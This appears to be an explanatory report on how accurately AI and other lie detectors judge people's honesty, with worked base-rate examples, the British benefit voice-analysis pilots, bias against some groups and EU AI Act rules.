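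Markowitz and Levine later tested newer models in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), giving 700 statements to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Average accuracy was 54.6%, almost the same as for humans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate. The strongest models available in December 2026 were not tested and might do better.

Each model applied one of seven theories about how people lie. Average accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% across the theories, but the share of statements that the models classified as lies ranged from 12% to 68%. When software controls access to medicine, benefits or services, the wording of its instructions could therefore change how many people it flags as lying without making it much better at identifying liars.

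#### Whether the lies had real stakes

Markowitz and Levine also used interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. The students who lied had a real reason to want to be believed, unlike people who write fake hotel reviews for a study, who lose nothing if a reader detects the lie. Accuracy on the interviews ranged from 30% to 73%, depending on the theory.

Court testimony has much higher stakes. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80% accuracy on transcripts of real trials, but were only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. This is the most encouraging result for high-stakes lies. However, Loconte and colleagues give trial transcripts as an example of data in which researchers infer who lied from the court's decision. A model could therefore score well by recognising testimony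 that a court would disbelieve, even when the witness told the truth.

### Voice and facial analysis

Voice analysis looks for changes in pitch and other features that might indicate stress. The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* explains that stress is not the same as deception. A patient may sound tense because the question is painful or the refill matters, while someone who has told the same lie many times may sound relaxed.

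*Detecting Deception* (2011), a review by the British Parliament's science office, POST, found that peer-reviewed research put voice analysis at about chance level, while companies selling the technology claimed higher accuracy. Early laboratory data on facial analysis suggested 67% accuracy, and researchers planned a trial at an immigration desk. Newer software can measure a voice or face much more precisely, but this helps only if liars differ consistently from honest people in the same situation.

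### Contradictions within an interview

An AI interviewer can compare a patient's answers during the interview. Suppose a patient says she takes her tablet every day, then mentions that she has three weeks of tablets left from last month's supply. The software can detect the mismatch from the meaning of the two answers, without any theory of how liars behave.

If a patient's answers about her tablets contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong, but the software can't tell why. She may have skipped tablets and hidden it, or she may have found an old packet. People also misunderstand questions, and a patient with memory problems may contradict herself often. Text-based lie detectors have long used inconsistencies as one cue among several, so their overall accuracy doesn't show how well a contradiction check works alone.

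Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients conceal something. If 20% of them contradict themselves, and 3% of the honest patients do so by mistake, software that looks for contradictions will flag 10 people who concealed something and about 29 who didn't. It can then ask a neutral question, such as "You said you take it every day but have some left over. Can you tell me more?" This lets honest patients explain the contradiction and gives those who lied a chance to correct their answer.

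The other 40 people would pass the check. Contradiction checks are better suited to detecting exaggeration than concealment. Someone who invents a disability has to keep a whole story straight, including when it began and what it prevents them from doing, while someone who denies suicidal thoughts only has to keep saying "no".

### Validity tests for exaggerated symptoms

The validity tests used in disability and ADHD assessments only compare a result with a cut-off, so software doesn't have to work out what someone is thinking to use them. An AI interviewer could put a test's questions into an ordinary conversation, where people might find them harder to recognise. But changing the wording or order could change how honest patients respond, so developers would have to establish new cut-offs.

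The recent results described earlier give little reason for confidence that AI can detect concealment. ChatGPT's advice helped students feign ADHD in Fuermaier and Niesten's experiment, and the classifier in *The Average Patient* did not reliably tell AI models from real patients. But the students feigned because researchers asked them to, and the models had nothing at stake, so neither study shows how many real applicants a validity test would catch.

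These tests look for exaggerated symptoms, so they are also of little use when people gain by seeming well, as when a patient hides a symptom to get a refill. Some questionnaires look for this kind of underreporting by asking about small faults that almost everyone has. Someone who claims never to lose their temper may be playing down other things as well.

Gratch and colleagues used a questionnaire of this general kind in their experiment with the animated interviewer. A high score suggests that someone wants to make a good impression, but it doesn't show which answer is false. A patient could admit to losing his temper and still hide suicidal thoughts, and a patient who presents herself as faultless might have no such thoughts.

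### Predicting suicide risk despite a denial

A service could estimate a patient's risk of harm without judging whether the patient is lying. Developers train a model on the records of many patients, some of whom later attempted suicide, and the model learns which features are more common among those who did. Important features include earlier attempts, some psychiatric diagnoses and past psychiatric hospital stays. Speech-based models use the same approach with features such as pace and pauses.

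Reports of how well these models work seem to conflict. *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails*, a plan for a pilot study of a model that uses health-care data, cites accuracy estimates in the high 0.80s to low 0.90s for suicide attempts and deaths. But the meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that such algorithms classified as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm. It found them no better than traditional risk scales, and rated most of the studies at high or unclear risk of bias.

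Both findings can be true, because suicide attempts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients will attempt suicide within a year. A model labels 50 patients as high risk, including 4 of the 10. It classifies 948 of the 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of almost 95%, but misses 6 of the 10 who will attempt suicide.

None of these figures shows how well a model identifies people who deny suicidal thoughts, because none gives its sensitivity among deniers alone. *AI-based algorithms trained with real-world data for suicide risk prevention* describes a Spanish project with 32,661 patients in its final data, of whom 2,764 had shown suicidal behaviour, defined to include active suicidal thoughts as well as attempts and deaths. A model could therefore do well partly by finding patients whose thoughts clinicians already knew about.

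Record-based models may be less accurate for people who conceal suicidal thoughts, because someone who has never told a clinician about them may have a record like a healthy patient's and get a low risk score. A speech-based model wouldn't depend on past disclosure in this way, but it would also need to be tested on people who had denied having such thoughts.

#### Why a risk score isn't evidence of lying

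Suppose a man attempted suicide eight years ago, recovered and now takes sertraline. He truthfully tells a refill chatbot that he has no suicidal thoughts. A model may still give him a high suicide-risk score because of the earlier attempt. If the model estimates a 10% chance that he will attempt suicide in the next year, 90 of 100 people like him won't. Some of the other 10 will have had no suicidal thoughts when they answered, because such thoughts can develop within days.

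The score is a reason to offer him more support, not to tell him that the software doubts his answer. If the service refuses refills to people with high scores, it also penalises patients for what they once told a doctor. Others may then keep such things out of their records, and the model would lose information it needs.

### Why most people a detector flags would be honest

Even if a lie detector were far more accurate than those described above, most of the people it flagged could be honest. Suppose an AI system interviews 1,000 people, 50 of whom conceal something. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 40 of the 50 who conceal, but also 190 of the 950 honest people. Only 40 of the 230 flags, about 17%, would be correct.

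In general, if *b* is the share of users who conceal:

share of flags that are right = *b* × sensitivity ÷ [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies this to other levels of accuracy. The first two rows use the average results for recent language models and for text-based programs, on the assumption that each is equally accurate with lies and true statements.

| Detector | People who conceal and get flagged, out of 50 | Honest people who get flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
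|---|---|---|---|
| 54.6% sensitivity and specificity | 27 | 431 | 6% |
| 74.4% sensitivity and specificity | 37 | 243 | 13% |
| 80% sensitivity and specificity | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 80% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 40 | 19 | 68% |

Picking users at random would be right 5% of the time, so the language models' average result would be only slightly better than chance. Raising specificity makes the biggest difference because honest people far outnumber those who conceal something.

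Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity classifies 800 of the 1,000 users correctly, whereas a program that called everyone honest would classify 950 correctly. Loconte and colleagues found the same weakness in the research they pooled. Where 90% of the statements belonged to one group, the average program was about 84% accurate, while always choosing the larger group would have been 90% accurate.

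POST cites a report from the US National Academies of Science, which found that even a test with 80% accuracy or more would raise unacceptably many false alarms when used on large populations to find something rare. A larger share of flags is correct where concealment is common. If 400 of the 1,000 users conceal something, the detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity flags 320 of them and 120 honest people, so 73% of its flags are correct.

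### Refusing people or offering them a conversation

The harm from false flags depends on what the service does next. If it refuses all 230 people in the example, 190 honest patients lose their medicine. So do the 40 who concealed something, and if they hid suicidal thoughts, they lose an antidepressant without getting any help.

The service could instead offer the 230 people a 20-minute conversation with a clinician, which would take about 77 hours of staff time. If half of the 40 who concealed suicidal thoughts disclosed them, 20 people could get help. Calling 230 people at random would reach only 11 or 12 who concealed such thoughts, and about 6 would disclose them. A detector much too weak to justify a refusal could still help a service decide whom to call first. A detector with 54.6% accuracy would not be useful for this, because 230 calls to people it flagged would reach only about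 14 of those who concealed.

#### The case for refusal

Refusal might discourage people from lying. The patient in the earlier inequality thought she had a 95% chance of a refill if she denied her suicidal thoughts and a 40% chance if she admitted them. If a detector would catch 80% of false denials, and catching one meant refusing the refill, denying the thoughts would leave her with only a 19% chance, so she would have good reason to tell the truth.

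But random refusals could also deter her from lying. If the service refused half of all the people who answered "no", chosen at random, her chance after a denial would fall to 47.5%. Hiding the thoughts would then be worth 7.5 points in access and 30 in other benefits, a total of 37.5, which is less than the 45 points against it. She would admit them, even though the service couldn't tell who was lying. An increase in disclosures after a service introduces a detector therefore doesn't show that the detector works. Random refusals would also deny refills to many honest patients who answered "no".

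#### What an accusation does to later answers

An honest patient whom the service wrongly accuses learns that telling the truth doesn't protect her. If she has a new symptom at her next refill, she may be more reluctant to report it, or may stop using the service.

There is some evidence that expecting a lie-detector test can lead people to tell the truth. POST describes an early British pilot of polygraph tests for convicted sex offenders under supervision. About 70% of those who took the tests disclosed something relevant to their supervision, compared with 14% of those who didn't. But the tested offenders were volunteers, so they may have been more willing to talk, and nobody knew whether some of the disclosures were false. A patient who feels accused can also leave, whereas these offenders remained under supervision after the test.

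The insurer Allianz considered voice analysis for motor claims but decided against it, partly because customers might feel they were automatically under suspicion. It also found the technology less cost-effective than ordinary fraud detection methods.

A service could make its calls less accusatory by including some patients whom the detector didn't flag. The clinician could then truthfully say that the service calls some patients after they request a refill. The extra calls would also help the service estimate how many people the detector misses.

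#### Whether a human should have the final decision

Clinicians who review the software's flags may not correct its mistakes. According to Loconte and colleagues, experiments suggest that human involvement tends to make an otherwise accurate lie detector less accurate, though people sometimes rely on it too heavily. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) concerns the opposite mistake, wrongly overruling software that is confident someone lied.

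A reviewer who sees only the transcript and the AI's flag has little basis for a better judgement than the AI's. A clinician who talks to the patient can learn something new, but should still decide what care the patient needs rather than whether the patient sounded honest, because unaided humans are poor judges of honesty.

### A voice detector in the British benefits system

At least one automated lie detector has been tested on real benefit claimants. Between 2007 and 2009, local authorities in Britain used Voice Risk Analysis on people claiming help with rent and council tax. The Israeli company Nemesysco made the software, and the contractor Capita supplied it.

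*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how voice risk analysis worked in four areas. Claimants filled in the usual paper form, then a member of staff called them. The caller began with simple questions, such as the claimant's name and address, so that the software could measure the normal pitch and tone of the claimant's voice. The caller then read a fixed script about income, savings and other circumstances. When the software detected a risk that an answer was untrue, the caller heard a beep and saw a message on the screen.

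The caller was not supposed to challenge the answer. At the end of the script, the caller put the claimant on hold and considered the alerts and other behaviour, such as nervous laughter. Most claimants judged low risk needed to do nothing more. Others had a second call, sent in documents or attended a formal interview. The authorities used the alerts to decide whom to investigate, not to refuse claims automatically.

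The first results looked promising. TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers* reported that Harrow Council, in London, had identified 119 claimants as high risk, about 12% of those it assessed. Investigators found that 43 of the 119 were receiving incorrect payments, and the council said it had saved £336,711.

By that count, about 36% of the flagged cases involved an incorrect payment. This doesn't show that the software could detect lies. Some of the 43 may have made honest mistakes or forgotten to report a change. More importantly, the published figures don't show how many incorrect payments the council would have found among the claimants the software cleared. If the rate in a random sample of them had also been 36%, the alerts would have been no better than chance at finding incorrect payments.

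Later results were poor. *DWP ditches lie detector plans*, published on Benefits and Work, a website for benefit claimants, reports that the software had any success in only 5 of 23 pilots. A news report copied into the forum thread *Lie detectors abandoned* says only one of the 12 authorities that tried it in benefit reviews reported success. The trials cost about £2.2 million.

The government's conclusion was more cautious than the critics'. In *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), the Department for Work and Pensions said it could not conclude that the software "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment", and had decided not to use it. The company involved argued that the system worked when authorities ran it properly.

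Staff told Adams and colleagues that the alerts were unreliable and that background noise sometimes set them off. The staff thought that speaking by phone and following the script did more than the alerts to bring out important information. This plausibly explains some of the successes, because a service that introduces a detector often changes its questions too. To separate the effects, researchers would have to make the same calls with the alerts randomly switched on or off.

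Most claimants didn't realise that software was analysing their voices, even though staff read out a message about it, so the pilots provide little evidence about how an open accusation affects honesty. Adams and colleagues also couldn't recruit enough honest claimants whom the software had wrongly marked as high risk, or enough people who had dropped their claims after a call. Those were the people most likely to have had a bad experience.

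The trial long predates current language models, but it remains useful because the claimants had real money at stake. None of the language-model experiments described above took place in a setting where people's answers affected their access to medicine, benefits or services.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 190 of 950 honest people. Suppose 200 of the 950 did the interview in their second language. The detector might have flagged 70 of them (35%) and 120 of the other 750 (16%). Its overall specificity would still be 80%, but honest second-language speakers would be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

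POST notes that staff in the British trial had difficulty using the software with people whose first language was not English and people with mental health problems or hearing difficulties. The four areas that Adams and colleagues studied typically excluded people from abroad and claimants who reported a learning disability or mental health problem. That protected some people from errors, but it also meant the results couldn't show how the software would perform with everyone, which matters for a service that renews antidepressants because it can't exclude people with mental health problems.

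Text-based detectors don't analyze accents but have other weaknesses. About 82% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used only English data, and some verbal signs of lying don't carry over between languages. A person writing in a second language may give fewer details because each sentence takes more effort, and someone with depression may do so because they are exhausted. Software that treats missing detail as a sign of lying could flag both.

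People also make some false statements without intending to deceive. POST points out that people with certain psychiatric disorders may fill gaps in their memory with things they believe to be true. Other people may be honest but nervous. Several potential claimants told Adams and colleagues that they expected to be anxious during a voice-analysis call and feared this would make them look high risk.

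A service that uses a detector would need to publish the detector's false-positive rate for each group. To calculate those rates, the service must know which people in each group were honest, so it needs independent checks on people the detector cleared as well as on those it flagged. It also needs enough honest people in each group. With only 20 honest deaf users, for instance, one extra false flag would change the rate by 5 percentage points.

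### Limits under European Union law

The EU's AI Act does not ban lie detection in general. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education among nine prohibited practices. It has been illegal in those settings since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as "high-risk", so it is legal but subject to stricter rules.

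The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression. A voice tool said to detect an intention to deceive would probably fit this definition. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) raise serious concerns about the science behind emotion recognition systems, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and also mention the systems' limited reliability.

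A detector that analyzes only typed words doesn't use biometric data, so it falls outside that definition. It can still be high-risk because of where an authority uses it. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks applications for sickness benefits for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a human. Although the human decides whether the claim is fraudulent, the system is high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend benefits.

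That category covers essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, but it might not cover a text-based detector at a private refill company. The Act also lists polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police use them (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) and when authorities use them in migration, asylum and border control (copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

Most of these stricter rules do not apply yet. A law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on the high-risk uses discussed here. Until then, an EU benefits office that analysed claimants' voices would not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though data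 protection law would still apply.
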